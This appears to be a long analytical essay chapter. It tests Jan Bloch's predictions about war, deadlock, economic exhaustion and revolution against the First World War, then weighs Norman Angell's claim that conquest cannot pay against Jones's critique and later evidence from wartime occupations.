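The war began with more movement than Bloch had expected. He had quoted an estimate that a well-defended modern fortress would hold out for at least 120 days, but heavy howitzers helped the German army take the forts of Liège in under two weeks. By early September 1914 the Germans were about thirty miles from Paris. The French attacked too, and about 27,000 of their soldiers died on 22 August alone. After the battle of the Marne turned the Germans back, each side tried to get round the other's northern flank until both reached the sea.

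By the winter, continuous trenches ran from the Swiss frontier to the North Sea, and for the next three years no attack moved them by more than about ten miles. The war lasted four years and three months; Bloch, following the Prussian field marshal Moltke, had predicted at least two years. He was right about the trenches, the deadlock and the length of the war, at least in France and Belgium. In the east, where the armies had fewer men to each mile, the front moved much further. A German and Austrian offensive that began at Gorlice in May 1915 had driven the Russians back about 300 miles by September.

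Some attacks went just as Bloch had described. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the battle of the Somme, the British army suffered 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead. The Newfoundland Regiment sent about 800 men forward at Beaumont-Hamel, where the guns had failed to silence the defenders. Hardly any got across, and about 700 became casualties, a higher proportion than Bloch's 336 out of 400. But a few miles further south that morning, more effective artillery had silenced the defenders. Most of the British and French attackers there got across, and their divisions took nearly all their objectives.

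Bloch had expected one or two such experiences to end assaults. But the British kept attacking on the Somme until November, and the armies launched new offensives in every year of the war. Between nine and ten million soldiers died. Bloch had underestimated how long governments would order attacks and how long soldiers would carry them out.

Defenders also suffered heavy losses. At Verdun in 1916, on common estimates, the French lost about 377,000 men and the Germans, who had begun the battle, about 337,000. Shellfire killed men in their trenches day after day, and the defenders lost many more in counter-attacks to recover lost positions. The defender's advantage was therefore very large in the first hours of an assault but much smaller over a battle of several months. The front stayed where it was mainly because the defender could bring up reserves by rail faster than the attacker could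 move men and guns forward across broken ground. Bloch gave part of this explanation when he wrote that defenders would fall back to a new position and wait for reinforcements.

Bloch was most clearly wrong about the rifle, which he expected to cause most of the casualties. In a large British sample, shells and mortar bombs caused 59 per cent of wounds and bullets, many from machine guns, caused 39 per cent. Bayonets caused 0.3 per cent, which supports Bloch against Dragomirov. He went wrong because he assumed gun crews would have to see their targets, which would expose them to enemy marksmen. By his figures, 100 sharpshooters at 880 yards could put a battery out of action in 2.4 minutes, and two equal artillery forces would destroy each other early in a battle. As History Today notes, he did not foresee indirect fire from heavy artillery, in which the guns stand out of sight, perhaps behind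 a hill, and an observer tells the crews where to aim. Rifles could not reach them there, so they could keep firing for weeks.

Stead had suspected that armies would run out of ammunition. Bloch told him that "of powder and shot there is always plenty", but he could have seen the problem in his own figures. He put the supply armies carried at 136 to 140 rounds per gun, or about 1,100 for a battery of eight, yet he had told Stead that a single battery would fire 1,450 rounds at one attack. By September 1914 the French commander-in-chief was warning his government of a shell shortage, and Britain had its own shell crisis in spring 1915. Factories later made up much of the shortfall, and British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before the Somme. Bloch had written that, between equal forces, one side could win decisively only if the other ran out of ammunition. Both sides ran short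 in the same months, and neither could exploit the other's shortage.

Bloch also predicted that armies would turn into mobs once marksmen had killed their officers, and that disease would kill several times as many soldiers as wounds. In the First World War, British officers died at a higher rate than their men, about 17 per cent compared with 12, but the army promoted others to replace them. Better medicine and sanitation kept deaths from disease far below deaths in battle in the British, French and German armies. Bloch had based both predictions on earlier wars and underestimated armies' ability to adapt.

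By 1918 the armies had also learned to attack, and the front began to move again. On 21 March the Germans bombarded the British lines for five hours instead of a week, used gas against the British guns and sent small groups of infantry past the strongest positions. They advanced about forty miles in two weeks. On 8 August, near Amiens, the Allies attacked with more than 400 tanks after locating most of the German batteries, and gained up to eight miles in a day. Tanks flattened the wire, so the infantry spent less time in the open, and shells falling just ahead of the infantry kept the defenders under cover.

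Each side lost about a million men in the Allied offensives from August to November. The German army was by then short of men and food, so exhaustion contributed a great deal to its defeat, as Bloch had expected. But he had also told Stead that no decisive war was possible, and this one ended with the Allies dictating terms to Germany.

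## Bloch's economic argument: long war, exhaustion and revolution

Bloch expected civilians, rather than armies, to decide a great war. Once the trenches had stopped both sides, he told Stead, the outcome would depend on how long the people at home could supply the men at the front and how much hardship they would bear. He said the future of war was "not fighting, but famine", followed by bankruptcy and the break-up of society.

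### From mobilisation to revolution

Bloch began his argument with the number of men a war would require. He expected the five main continental powers to call up more than ten million soldiers. Germany would take 31 per cent of its people aged 20 to 50, France 47 per cent and Russia 15 per cent. Farms would lose workers and horses just when the armies needed more food.

Trade would stop at the same time, because the enemy's markets would close and hostile cruisers would make the sea unsafe. In the Crimean War, Britain lost only its Russian grain, yet British wheat prices rose by 80 per cent. Factories without materials or customers would shut, and their workers would lose their wages when bread was most expensive. Few had much in savings. In Saxony, the average savings-bank deposit was about £18, and the banks held only £350,000 in cash against deposits of £32.9 million.

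Bloch expected that governments would need far more money and collect less tax. In 1870 Prussian state loans lost a quarter of their value, and bank and railway shares lost 35 per cent. He thought new loans would be very hard to sell in such a market, so governments would print money. Prices would then rise further, increasing the cost of the war.

Revolution was the last step in Bloch's argument. He noticed that socialism was strongest in the German districts with too little grain, such as Saxony, which grew only about half of what it needed. He doubted that armies full of Socialists would hand back their rifles when the fighting ended. He had in mind the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871, after Germany defeated France.

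### What each country would spend and lack

The table gives Bloch's figures for a war in 1896. The last column shows how long each country would go without wheat, barley and rye once its own harvest ran out, based on its imports in 1894-95.

| Country | Men mobilised | Cost per day | Days without grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,550,000 | £1,020,000 | 102 |
| Austria-Hungary | 1,304,000 | £521,600 | 7 |
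| Italy | 1,281,000 | £512,400 | 75 |
| France | 2,554,000 | £1,021,600 | 36 |
| Russia | 2,800,000 | £1,120,000 | none (surplus) |
| Britain | not included | not included | 274 |

Bloch allowed eight shillings a day for each soldier, so the five armies, with about 10.5 million men in total, would cost £4.2 million a day. A year of war would cost about £1,500 million, more than his estimate for all of Europe's wars between Waterloo and 1878. He estimated that aid to soldiers' families would add another £198,000 a day.

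His food figures contain mistakes. The import figures printed beside them imply 85 days for Germany, not 102, and 217 for Britain, not 274. He also wrote that Britain would be without wheat for 333 days, but he had counted each quarter of home-grown wheat as 28 pounds, when a quarter weighs about 480. With the correct weight, his figures give about 260 days. Even after these corrections, Britain depended on imports far more than any other power.

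Counting in days was also misleading, because it implied that people would eat normally until the grain ran out and then eat nothing. If a government rations grain from the start, a gap of 102 days means 28 per cent less each day. People can partly make up this serious loss with potatoes or grain meant for animals. Bloch's figures measured how dependent each country was on imports, but they could not be used to predict when it would have to surrender.

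### How governments found the money

Stead doubted that lack of money had ever prevented a war. He recalled that Lord Derby, the British foreign secretary, had been sure in 1876 that Russia could not afford to fight for Bulgaria, but Russia went to war anyway. Bloch answered that modern societies ran on credit, so the old examples no longer applied.

Bloch's chapter on France contained evidence against his argument. After 1871 France paid Germany £200 million, rebuilt its army and added about £560 million to its national debt. By Bloch's account, it raised all this money at home. The government of a rich country with many small savers could evidently borrow enormous sums from them, even after losing a war.

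In August 1914 Bloch seemed to be right. Stock exchanges closed, several governments stopped exchanging banknotes for gold, and more than a fifth of German trade-union members were out of work. But by the following spring employers were short of labour. Mobilisation had taken a considerable share of the workforce, according to 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies*, and arms production needed much of the capacity that had gone into machinery and consumer goods. Bloch had said that only factories supplying the armies would stay open. He did not foresee how many other factories would switch to supplying the armies, or how many of their jobs women would take.

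Governments took control of much of this production. Germany set up an office to allocate raw materials in the first month of the war, and in December 1916 made all men between 17 and 60 liable for war work. Britain created a Ministry of Munitions in 1915. France brought hundreds of thousands of skilled workers back from the front to make shells.

Public spending rose to levels that Bloch would have thought impossible. The French and German governments spent about 10 per cent of national output in 1913 and close to 50 per cent by 1916, according to Scientific American's *Economies at War 1916* (2016), which takes its figures from Broadberry and Harrison's history of the war economies. In Britain, household consumption fell from 77 per cent of national spending in 1913 to 60 per cent in 1917 as the state's share grew.

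Bloch underestimated the cost of a great-power war. In 1917-18 the British government alone spent more than £7 million a day, including loans to its allies. Prices had nearly doubled by then, but even at pre-war prices this was close to what he had expected five powers to spend together.

Britain paid for more than a quarter of its wartime spending from taxes, and raised the standard rate of income tax from about 6 per cent to 30 per cent. France and Germany relied much more on loans. The German government sold nearly 100 billion marks' worth of war bonds to the public in nine campaigns. Bloch had assumed that every European country would have to rely on its own resources, but Britain and France also borrowed heavily in the United States, which let them import food and munitions that they could not have paid for from current exports.

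Bloch was right about paper money and inflation. By the end of 1918 prices had more than doubled in Britain, France and Germany, and in Austria the cost of living had risen more than tenfold. He was also partly right about bankruptcy, though it came too late to stop the fighting. Russia's new Bolshevik government repudiated the tsarist state's debts in February 1918. Germans who had bought war bonds lost almost all the money they had put in to the inflation of 1923. France kept paying its debts, but by 1928 the franc was worth a fifth of its pre-war value in gold. Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million to more than £7,000 million, and in the 1920s interest payments reached as much as two-fifths of government spending.

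### Hunger in Britain and Germany

Bloch's figures implied that Britain would be the first country to starve. He wrote that "a few swift cruisers" could interrupt its trade, causing unemployment, famine and probably attempts at revolution. But by the spring of 1915 the Royal Navy and its allies had hunted down nearly all of Germany's cruisers overseas.

Submarines were far more dangerous. In April 1917 they sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, and the head of the British navy warned that the country could not go on if such losses continued. The navy then began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and losses fell. Farmers ploughed up pasture, and in 1918 they harvested about 50 percent more wheat than in 1916. The government subsidised bread and, from early 1918, rationed sugar, meat and fats, but it never had to ration bread. Bloch had identified a real weakness, but a rich country with a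 strong navy and access to American supplies was able to survive it.

Germany was much shorter of food, and its politicians had known of the danger for years. Bloch reported that a secret committee of the German parliament had considered bringing in grain from Egypt through the Suez Canal and Italy, which he thought hopeless in wartime. Another German writer had proposed state granaries large enough to feed civilians as well as the army, but Bloch doubted that parliaments would pay for them. Germany went to war in 1914 without such a reserve.

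The British blockade cut off most of Germany's overseas trade, including fodder and the Chilean nitrates used in both fertiliser and explosives. German chemists learned to make nitrates from the air, but the army took most of them for shells. With less fertiliser and fewer men and horses, German farmers harvested about half as much grain in 1917 as in 1913. In estimating 102 days, Bloch counted only the loss of imports. He warned elsewhere in the book that harvests would fall, but did not estimate by how much.

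Bread rationing began in Berlin early in 1915. After the potato crop failed in 1916, people in the cities lived largely on turnips that winter, and by the summer of 1917 the official ration was down to about 1,000 calories a day. In December 1918 the German health authorities blamed the blockade for 763,000 civilian deaths, while a 1928 study put the number at 424,000. The government's mistakes made the hunger worse. For example, it fixed the price of grain before the price of meat, so farmers fed grain to their animals.

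Even so, Germany fought on for almost two years after the turnip winter. The army ate better than the civilians, farmers kept food for themselves, and many city families bought on the black market or went to the countryside to find potatoes. Hunger weakened the country and turned many people against the government, but far more slowly than one would expect from Bloch's figures.

### Why Russia and Austria-Hungary broke first

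Russia and Austria-Hungary had almost nothing to fear from a loss of imported grain. Bloch wrote that Russia could "sustain a war indefinitely" and would not be forced to surrender even if it lost both its capitals. The Russian monarchy fell in March 1917, when enemy forces were still hundreds of miles from either city.

He based his confidence on Russia's size and its farms. Russia exported about four million tons of wheat, barley and rye a year, and in a war that grain would stay in the country. Most of its soldiers would be peasants, whose families and village communes could keep farming and make up for the missing men by working on Sundays and holidays. Factory workers who lost their jobs would go back to their villages. The Russians were also used to paper money.

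Bloch thought Russia would have these advantages only in a defensive war, and that invading Germany or Austria would turn them into handicaps. He estimated that two years of fighting would cost 5,000 million roubles, and that paper money might lose three-quarters of its value. He therefore concluded that a war would be no less ruinous for Russia than for its enemies, though for different reasons. But he expected the "gravest popular commotions" in Western Europe.

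The grain did stay in Russia after 1914, especially once the Ottoman Empire entered the war and closed the route out of the Black Sea, but too little of it reached the cities. Factories that had made cloth, nails and ploughs were now making shells, so peasants could buy little with the money they earned, and that money was losing value. Many preferred to keep their grain or feed it to their animals. Large estates, which sold a larger share of their crop than peasants did, could not find enough labourers. The railways, overloaded with troops and munitions, could not deliver all the grain that was for sale.

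The factory workers did not go home either. Their number in Petrograd (called St Petersburg until 1914) grew by about 60 per cent during the war. On 8 March 1917 women from the city's textile mills went on strike and marched to demand bread. Within days the soldiers of the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds. Most of them were peasants, and Bloch had described peasant soldiers as simple men with no interest in politics, who would do as they were told. The Tsar abdicated on 15 March.

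Bloch had most of the facts he needed to predict this. He knew that Russians had few savings, that the larger landowners held most of the spare grain, and that the army would fill the railways. But he treated the spare grain mainly as a problem for its sellers. He expected prices to fall without exports, reducing farmers' income, but prices rose and the towns suffered.

Economic historians have since explained why farming countries did so badly. In *The Economics of World War I*, Broadberry and Harrison argue that the size of a country's resources mattered greatly, but that its level of development also mattered, because rich countries could put a larger share of their resources into the war. According to a World Economic Forum article (2014), this was harder for poorer economies such as Russia and Hungary because their people needed much of the output to live on and their administrations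 were too weak to mobilise the rest. Britain could tax incomes, sell bonds and issue ration books, while Russian officials had far fewer means of collecting grain from thousands of villages.

Austria-Hungary had similar trouble, and its politics made it worse. Bloch assumed that Hungary would have to give its surplus grain to Austria. But Hungary's own government kept most of it for Hungarians and the army, and by 1917 was sending Austria only a small fraction of the pre-war amount. The Russians had also overrun Galicia, one of Austria's main farming provinces, in the first months of the war. When the government cut the flour ration in January 1918, hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike in Vienna and other cities. In October the empire's national groups began to declare independence.

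Germany's revolution followed in November 1918. At the end of October, sailors in the fleet off Wilhelmshaven had refused to put to sea for a last battle. The navy arrested many of them and moved some of the ships to Kiel, where a rising began on 3 November. Six days later the Kaiser lost his throne. Bloch correctly predicted that a long war would bring revolution, but not where it would start. Britain had no revolution, although it had the largest food deficit. France had large strikes in 1917 and mutinies in about half of its army's divisions, but its government survived.

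Hunger was only one cause of these revolutions. By March 1917 Russia had lost Poland and millions of men, and by the time the German sailors mutinied, their high command had already asked for an armistice. Civilians in Britain, France and Italy also endured years of hardship, but they could still hope to win. The combination of exhaustion and defeat brought governments down. Bloch thought nobody could win, and he did not allow for the difference winning would make.

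### Why slow ruin deters less

Bloch hoped that the prospect of ruin would deter governments from going to war. The ruin he described did occur, but most of it came late in the war. The Tsar fell 31 months after the war began and the Kaiser after 51.

A government that expects to win in six months has little reason to worry about the third year of a war. Suppose that ministers count ruin as a loss of 100 and victory as a gain of 30. If ruin is certain and immediate, no sensible minister will choose war. But if ruin comes only in a long war, and they see a one-in-five chance of that, the expected loss is 20, and the war looks worth the risk. They may be badly wrong about the odds, but they will have no proof of that until the war has started. Bloch wrote that a war might be short and decisive, whatever the military writers said.

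The prospect of exhaustion deters only a government that expects to be exhausted first. If exhaustion decides a war, the side that holds out longer can dictate terms, as the Allies did in 1918, so each side can hope to outlast the other. Bloch concluded that a long war would favor states that could feed themselves, and a Russian general might easily have taken this as a reason to fight Germany.

Governments also decided whether to keep fighting one year at a time, rather than choosing at the outset between peace and four years of war. Each spring they could launch another offensive, which might bring victory, or accept a compromise that would leave them with nothing to show for the men they had already lost. Bloch foresaw this problem, writing that any government would find it very difficult to make peace because the results would seem far too small for the sacrifices. He added that stopping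 without success might easily set off a revolution. He had expected fear of revolution to keep governments from going to war, but it also gave them a reason to continue once they were fighting.

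## Angell's argument that conquest cannot pay

Bloch thought that a great war would exhaust both sides before either could win it. Angell let the attacker win. In the first part of *The Great Illusion* he imagined a German army in London and a British fleet in Hamburg, and asked what the victors could take home. His answer was nothing, and he reached it in six steps:

1. The wealth of an industrial country rests on credit and contracts. Shares, bank deposits and bills (written promises to pay on a set date) are worth something only while people expect others to pay what they owe.
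2. A conqueror who seizes property breaks those contracts. Because banks in different countries lend to one another, the crash spreads to his own country and costs him more than he took.
3. He must therefore leave private property alone.
4. If he does, the wealth of an annexed province stays with the people who live there.
5. A fleet cannot capture trade, since customers buy from whoever makes the best offer.
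6. An indemnity, a sum that the loser pays after a war, does not enrich the country that receives it.

Angell applied his argument that conquest cannot pay only to industrial countries with settled populations. He accepted that Rome had profited from slaves and the Normans from English land. He thought the division of labour, the telegraph and international banking had since made conquest unprofitable, and that most of this change had come in the previous forty years.

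Jones (1915), a lecturer in economics at Glasgow, examined these steps one by one in *The Economics of War and Conquest*. He pointed out that "war does not pay" can mean either that the gains are smaller than the cost of the war or that there are no gains at all. He accepted that the gains were smaller than the cost but rejected Angell's claim that there were none. On his view, a quick and cheap victory might still be worth having.

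### The looted Bank of England

A reader had written to a London paper about the day when German soldiers would carry off the gold in the Bank of England. Angell argued that Germany would lose more than it gained. The Bank held the reserves of all the other British banks, so depositors would rush to withdraw their money and every bank would stop paying. Merchants all over the world settled their debts with bills payable in London, and those bills would become worthless to their foreign owners, many of whom were German. Interest rates in Berlin would shoot up, share prices would fall, and German exporters would lose the London credit on which they had built much of their trade. The loot would amount to a few sovereigns per soldier, because the Bank kept little gold.

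The American panic of 1907 made Angell's argument plausible. It forced the Bank of England to raise its interest rate to 7 per cent, and London had to draw gold from seventeen countries to meet the demand from New York.

Jones objected to the order of events in Angell's argument. Angell assumed that German and British banks would still be doing business when the army reached London, but war makes trading with the enemy illegal from the first day, and the financial panic of 1914 came before any conquest. If the outbreak of war costs German finance 100, and looting the Bank then costs another 5 but brings in 10, the war is a large net loss, but the looting still pays once the war has begun.

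The objection does not refute Angell's further point that a plundering government would find it harder to borrow after the war. He noted that Brazil and Argentina had often defaulted on their debts a generation earlier but now paid on time, because their banks and businesses had come to depend on foreign credit. Fear of losing that credit might also deter a conqueror from plunder, but only if it expected to need foreign lenders again.

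### Taking goods instead of gold

An accountant who feared the Germans conceded to Angell that they could not profitably sack the Bank of England. He thought they would instead make the British work for them and take everything the British earned above a bare living. Angell replied that this surplus would vanish, because mills, railways and music halls make their profits from people buying clothes, travelling and going out. The conqueror could take the money only by stopping this spending, which would destroy the profits.

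Jones called this a fallacy. A conqueror cannot seize a service such as a train journey, but can take rails and engines, or demand two battleships a year. The defeated government would tax its people to pay its own shipyards for the ships. If a country produces goods worth 100 a year and its government uses taxes to buy goods worth 20 for the conqueror, producers still sell 100, but the people live on 80. Jones added that if one country could not take goods from another without payment, it could not receive them as a gift either, so Australia could not give Britain a warship and Americans could not send food to Belgium.

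Angell had foreseen part of this objection. He admitted that an economist might expect the conquerors to spend what the conquered no longer could, but thought that no army could control where the money went. A German who sold cinema machines to a Glasgow suburb would lose his customers, and the Germans enriched by the tribute might prefer champagne and cigars, which would benefit France and Cuba. Angell was right that a tribute could hurt particular German firms, but Germans would still gain the goods they bought with it.

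### Alsace-Lorraine

A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued Alsace-Lorraine at £66 million and thought its taxes, about £8 million a year, had passed from France to Germany. Angell answered that Germany had also acquired the people who owned the property, and they still owned it. The province paid only about £1 million a year into the imperial treasury, the same rate per head as victorious Prussia. He added that, by the critic's arithmetic, the British should be drawing about £1,000 million a year from their empire. He thought annexing a province did not enrich a nation, just as Londoners would not grow richer if London annexed the county of Hertford.

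Jones found several gains that this left out. Besides the £1 million, the province's people paid customs, excise, stamp and inheritance duties to the empire. The empire owned the province's railways and kept the profits, whereas other German states kept their own railway profits. Annexation also enlarged the area in which Germans could trade without tariffs and spread the national debt over more taxpayers. Jones imagined two countries, each with 100 million people and £100 million a year to pay in interest. If one takes a province of 20 million people from the other, the yearly charge per person falls from 20 shillings to under 17 in the country that gains the province and rises to 25 in the one that loses it.

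These gains were probably small for the average German, because the province had less than 4 per cent of the empire's population. But Angell measured profit by the income of ordinary citizens, and a government that expects another war may care more about the total of men, taxes and raw materials it controls. He came close to admitting this when he wrote that a Dutchman under German rule would pay heavier taxes and serve longer in the army. The German state would have gained both the taxes and the service.

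Angell listed the Thomas-Gilchrist process, which made good steel from ore containing phosphorus, among the causes of German growth that had nothing to do with the war of 1870. But most of that ore lay in the part of Lorraine that Germany annexed after the war, which by 1913 supplied about three-quarters of the iron ore mined in Germany. Angell could fairly have answered that without the annexation, German steelmakers would have bought the ore from France. That would have worked nearly as well in peacetime, but no government could count on buying ore from an enemy during a war.

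### What bond prices can prove

Angell's most quoted evidence came from the stock exchange. A 3 per cent bond pays £3 a year on each £100 of debt, and investors pay more for it when they think their money is safe. Belgian 3 per cent bonds traded at 96 and German ones at 82, although Belgium had a small army and Germany had one of the most powerful in the world. Norway's bonds also traded far above Russia's. Angell concluded that investors knew a conqueror could not confiscate modern wealth. He even concluded that the more heavily a nation armed to protect its wealth, the less secure that wealth became.

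The table gives the prices he printed in 1913 and those Jones took from the 1914 edition. The yield is the yearly interest divided by the price, so a lower yield means investors had more confidence in the borrower.

| Government bond | Price, 1913 edition | Yield | Price, 1914 edition | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian 3% | 96 | 3.1% | not given | |
| Dutch 3% | not given | | 77½ | 3.9% |
| German 3% | 82 | 3.7% | 75 | 4.0% |
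| Norwegian 3½% | 102 | 3.4% | 88 | 4.0% |
| Russian 3½% | 81 | 4.3% | 78 | 4.5% |
| French 3% | 98 | 3.1% | not given | |

The 1914 edition compared Germany with the Netherlands instead of Belgium, and the gap shrank from 14 points to 2½. Jones attributed the remaining gap to the stage each economy had reached. The Dutch had been accumulating capital for centuries and lent it abroad, while Germany and Russia were still borrowing to build up their industries, and countries short of capital pay more to borrow it. He also cited the size of a government's debt, its record of repayment, and the state of trade. He complained that Angell had not compared the Netherlands with France or Britain, which were also rich, long-established lenders but were heavily armed.

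Angell did give the price of French bonds in his chapter on the indemnity, where he used it to show that France was better off than Germany. The price was 98, higher than that of Belgian bonds. Yet France drafted a larger share of its young men than Germany did, so Germany's army can hardly explain why investors avoided its bonds.

An obvious objection was that treaties and the rivalry of the great powers protected small states. Angell replied that the people who said this usually also called treaties waste paper. He also distinguished the security of a state's independence from the security of its wealth. Belgium might lose its independence tomorrow, he argued, but everyone in finance knew that Germany would have to leave its wealth untouched. Jones answered that lenders were betting on Belgium's independence. If Germany annexed Belgium, it would take over the Belgian debt, and the bonds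 would sell at the German price.

Even a real danger of annexation would hardly have lowered the price of a Belgian bond. Suppose that investors would pay 97 for the bond if Belgium were certain to stay independent, and 82 after annexation. With a one-in-fifteen chance of annexation, the price would be 96. A bond's price reflects how much lenders expect to be repaid, so a high price could mean that they think an invasion unlikely or that they think it harmless. The price also doesn't measure what an invader would gain.

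Angell had better evidence that small countries could prosper. He cited the French statistician Bertillon, who estimated the wealth of an average middle-aged German at 9,000 francs and that of a Dutchman at 16,000. The comparison shows that a country can be rich without a large army or a large territory. But, as Jones remarked, it does not answer the question of whether Germany was richer than it would have been without its conquests.

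### Fleets, tariffs and colonies

Angell disputed the claim, shared by British and German navalists, that sea power brought trade. He argued that a merchant in Argentina buying cutlery did not consider how many battleships the seller's country had. Norway had almost three times as much merchant shipping per head as Britain and hardly any navy. Swiss and Belgian firms were taking business away from British firms in Canada, even though it was a British possession. Angell also argued that Germany could not take over Britain's markets after a victory at sea, because it would have to produce several times as much as before, and its customers would still need buyers for their own goods.

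Jones thought Angell's argument held if everyone traded freely, but that a victor could change the tariffs. If Germany conquered Britain, it might force the British to tax imports from every other country and admit German goods free. The world as a whole might lose twenty shillings while Germany gained ten. Britain had already used its power to keep Chinese ports open to trade, and small states had benefited without paying for a fleet.

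Someone had put a similar point to Angell before the war, citing the treaty of 1871, in which Germany made France promise to treat its goods as well as any other country's. Angell answered that the promise also helped France by limiting tariff wars. He added that British ports had been open to German goods for sixty years, and that Germany had put tariffs on British goods without a war. His answer was good for a quarrel with free-trading Britain but weaker for countries with high tariffs, where force might open a market that negotiation could not.

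Angell argued that Britain did not really own Canada or Australia, which governed themselves, set their own tariffs and could refuse to join its wars. In 1908 three-quarters of Britain's overseas trade was with countries outside its empire. Britain had 38 per cent of Argentina's foreign trade and 36 per cent of Canada's. The British government spent £250 million to defeat the Boers, then let a Boer-led Transvaal keep the rules against Indian residents that had been one of Britain's grievances before the war.

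Jones complained that Angell moved between three claims: that nobody could conquer Canada, that a conqueror could not make it obey, and that its obedience would be worthless. Only the third concerns whether conquest pays. Angell also said that colonies ruled from London were not very different from the self-governing ones. India is a serious exception, since Indian taxpayers supported a large army that Britain used from Africa to China.

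### The French indemnity

The strongest evidence that war could pay was the £200 million that France handed over after its defeat in 1871. Robert Giffen, a British statistician, calculated in 1872 that Germany had come out £174 million ahead after war costs. Angell replied that the events of the following years invalidated this calculation. The money drove up German prices, which hurt exporters, and fed speculation that ended in the crash of 1873. In 1875 the bank rate was 3 per cent in Paris and between 4 and 6 per cent in Berlin. Between 1872 and 1877 savings-bank deposits fell by about a fifth in Germany and rose by about a fifth in France. In 1879 Bismarck told the German parliament that France was coping better than Germany with the bad times.

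Most of this evidence does not show that the indemnity was to blame. Jones pointed out that the slump was almost worldwide and followed panics in Vienna and New York. Britain, which had received no indemnity, suffered about as badly. German investors had founded too many railways and ironworks, gold was scarce, and the harvests of 1875, 1876 and 1877 failed. The bank rate is not evidence against the indemnity either, since it was higher in Berlin than in Paris every year from 1876 to 1908. France looked busy in the 1870s partly because it was making goods for export and getting nothing back for them. Jones compared treating this as prosperity to believing that a boy who breaks windows is good for trade because he makes work for the glazier. When German companies failed, their factories remained and others later used them.

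Angell's second argument did not depend on the slump. After the war France enlarged its army, so Germany had to add 100,000 men to its own and keep them for forty years, at a cost of at least £200 million. Angell thought this alone wiped out the profit. But he was comparing money that Germany received at once with money that it spent over four decades. His figure comes to £5 million a year, which a fund of about £99 million in 1871 would have covered at 4 per cent interest, roughly what Germany paid on its loans. That leaves some £75 million of Giffen's surplus. The cost of guarding against French revenge also came at least as much from the annexation of Alsace-Lorraine as from the indemnity.

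The French indemnity almost certainly left Germany richer than it would have been without it. Circumstances unusually favoured the victor, because the war had been short, France was rich and had good credit, and German troops stayed on French soil until the last instalment arrived in 1873. The Allies did much worse after 1918. They demanded 132,000 million gold marks from Germany in 1921 and had received about 20,000 million when payments stopped in the early 1930s.

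### Belgium and France under German occupation

From the autumn of 1914 Germany held almost the whole of Belgium, one of the small rich countries in Angell's examples. The Belgian central bank had already sent its gold to London. In December the occupiers began to charge the Belgian provinces 40 million francs a month, or 480 million a year, somewhat less than a tenth of Belgium's prewar national income. By 1917 they were charging 60 million a month. They also took coal, machinery, metals and horses, and in 1916 and 1917 they deported about 120,000 workers.

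Belgian output collapsed at the same time. The Allied blockade cut off raw materials, many firms and workers refused to produce for the enemy, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their jobs. An American-led commission brought in food to keep them alive. Germany could therefore take a good deal by force, but much less than a working Belgian economy could have supplied. In the spring of 1915, Jones already thought Germany was unlikely to suffer economically for these seizures if it won.

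Occupied France yielded far more after 1940. The armistice made the French government pay for the occupation, and Germany set the charge at 400 million francs a day, well above what its troops there cost. Germany also fixed the exchange rate to raise the mark's value sharply against the franc. The French government taxed, borrowed and printed money to pay, and the Germans spent it on French food, wine, aircraft parts and trucks.

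Commonly used estimates put France's payments to Germany at over a third of French national income in 1941 and 1942 and about half in 1943. French output had fallen by about two-fifths by then, so Angell was right that a conqueror damages what he seizes. But the 1943 payments still equalled nearly a third of France's annual prewar output. The Netherlands, Belgium and Norway also paid very heavily.

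The Germans did this without confiscating most French businesses. The owners kept their factories, signed contracts and received payment in francs, while French taxpayers bore the loss. Angell had reasoned that a conqueror who must leave property alone gains nothing, but the Germans took the output while leaving most of the property in French hands, as Jones had said a conqueror could.

Germany even looted central banks. Belgium had sent about 200 tonnes of gold to France for safety, and the French authorities handed it over. The Reichsbank, the German central bank, sold much of its gold to Switzerland for Swiss francs, which other neutral countries accepted. German banks did not suffer a run, because the government had controlled foreign payments since the early 1930s and no longer depended on foreign lenders.

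The political scientist Peter Liberman studied these occupations, along with the Ruhr in 1923-24 and the Japanese and Soviet empires, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He concluded that a ruthless invader can profit from conquering a modern industrial society. Such a society produces far more than its people need to survive, and its tax offices, banks and railways help the occupier collect the surplus. Most people keep working because they need wages, and a fairly small police force can stop them from organising resistance. The contrast with the occupied Soviet Union supports his conclusion. The occupied territory was much larger and poorer than France, and fighting and scorched-earth tactics had wrecked it. The historian Alexander Dallin estimated that Germany got about a seventh as much from it as from France.

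Liberman's evidence disproves the claim that a conqueror gets nothing, but it does not show that Germany's wars were profitable, since the tribute from France helped pay for a larger war that ended with Germany in ruins. Both occupations took place in wartime, so neither shows how long a victor could have kept up such demands in peacetime, when it would have wanted trading partners and loans.

Production has also changed since 1944. Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that multinational companies have made conquest less rewarding by spreading the stages of manufacture over many countries. A captured factory may make only one component, using designs held in a second country and machines from a third. Angell made a similar point about cinema machines when he wrote that an army would control only one party to a transaction that involved many. Brooks has the stronger case, because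 parts and designs are harder to replace than customers. But his argument applies mainly to the most advanced economies, since an invader who seizes an oilfield or a wheat-growing province can still sell what it produces.

### Whether states fight for profit

Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American admiral whose books on sea power had influenced every large navy, attacked *The Great Illusion* in the *North American Review* in 1912. In the passage that Angell reprinted, Mahan wrote that nations were "under no illusion as to the unprofitableness of war in itself", and that anyone who regarded the world as governed only by self-interest was living in a world that did not exist. If Mahan was right, governments would still fight over rights, honour or power even if Angell proved all six steps of his argument.

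Angell first pointed out that Mahan had contradicted himself. Barely four years earlier, Mahan had written that nations could not be expected to act consistently from any motive except interest, and that industry led to markets, and markets to control and naval bases. Mahan had defended himself by saying that human motives were mixed, as bronze is a mix of copper and tin. Angell replied that bronze without tin is no longer bronze, so removing the profit motive would change how states behaved even if it was only one motive among several.

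Angell then argued that the other motives could not sustain a modern war by themselves. Building battleships and training an army took years, and taxpayers would not keep paying once their anger had passed. He also argued that armies could no longer fight for ideas, because every country now contained Catholics and Protestants, socialists and conservatives, and each group had more in common with its fellows abroad than with its opponents at home. He expected wars over political ideas to die out as religious persecution had.

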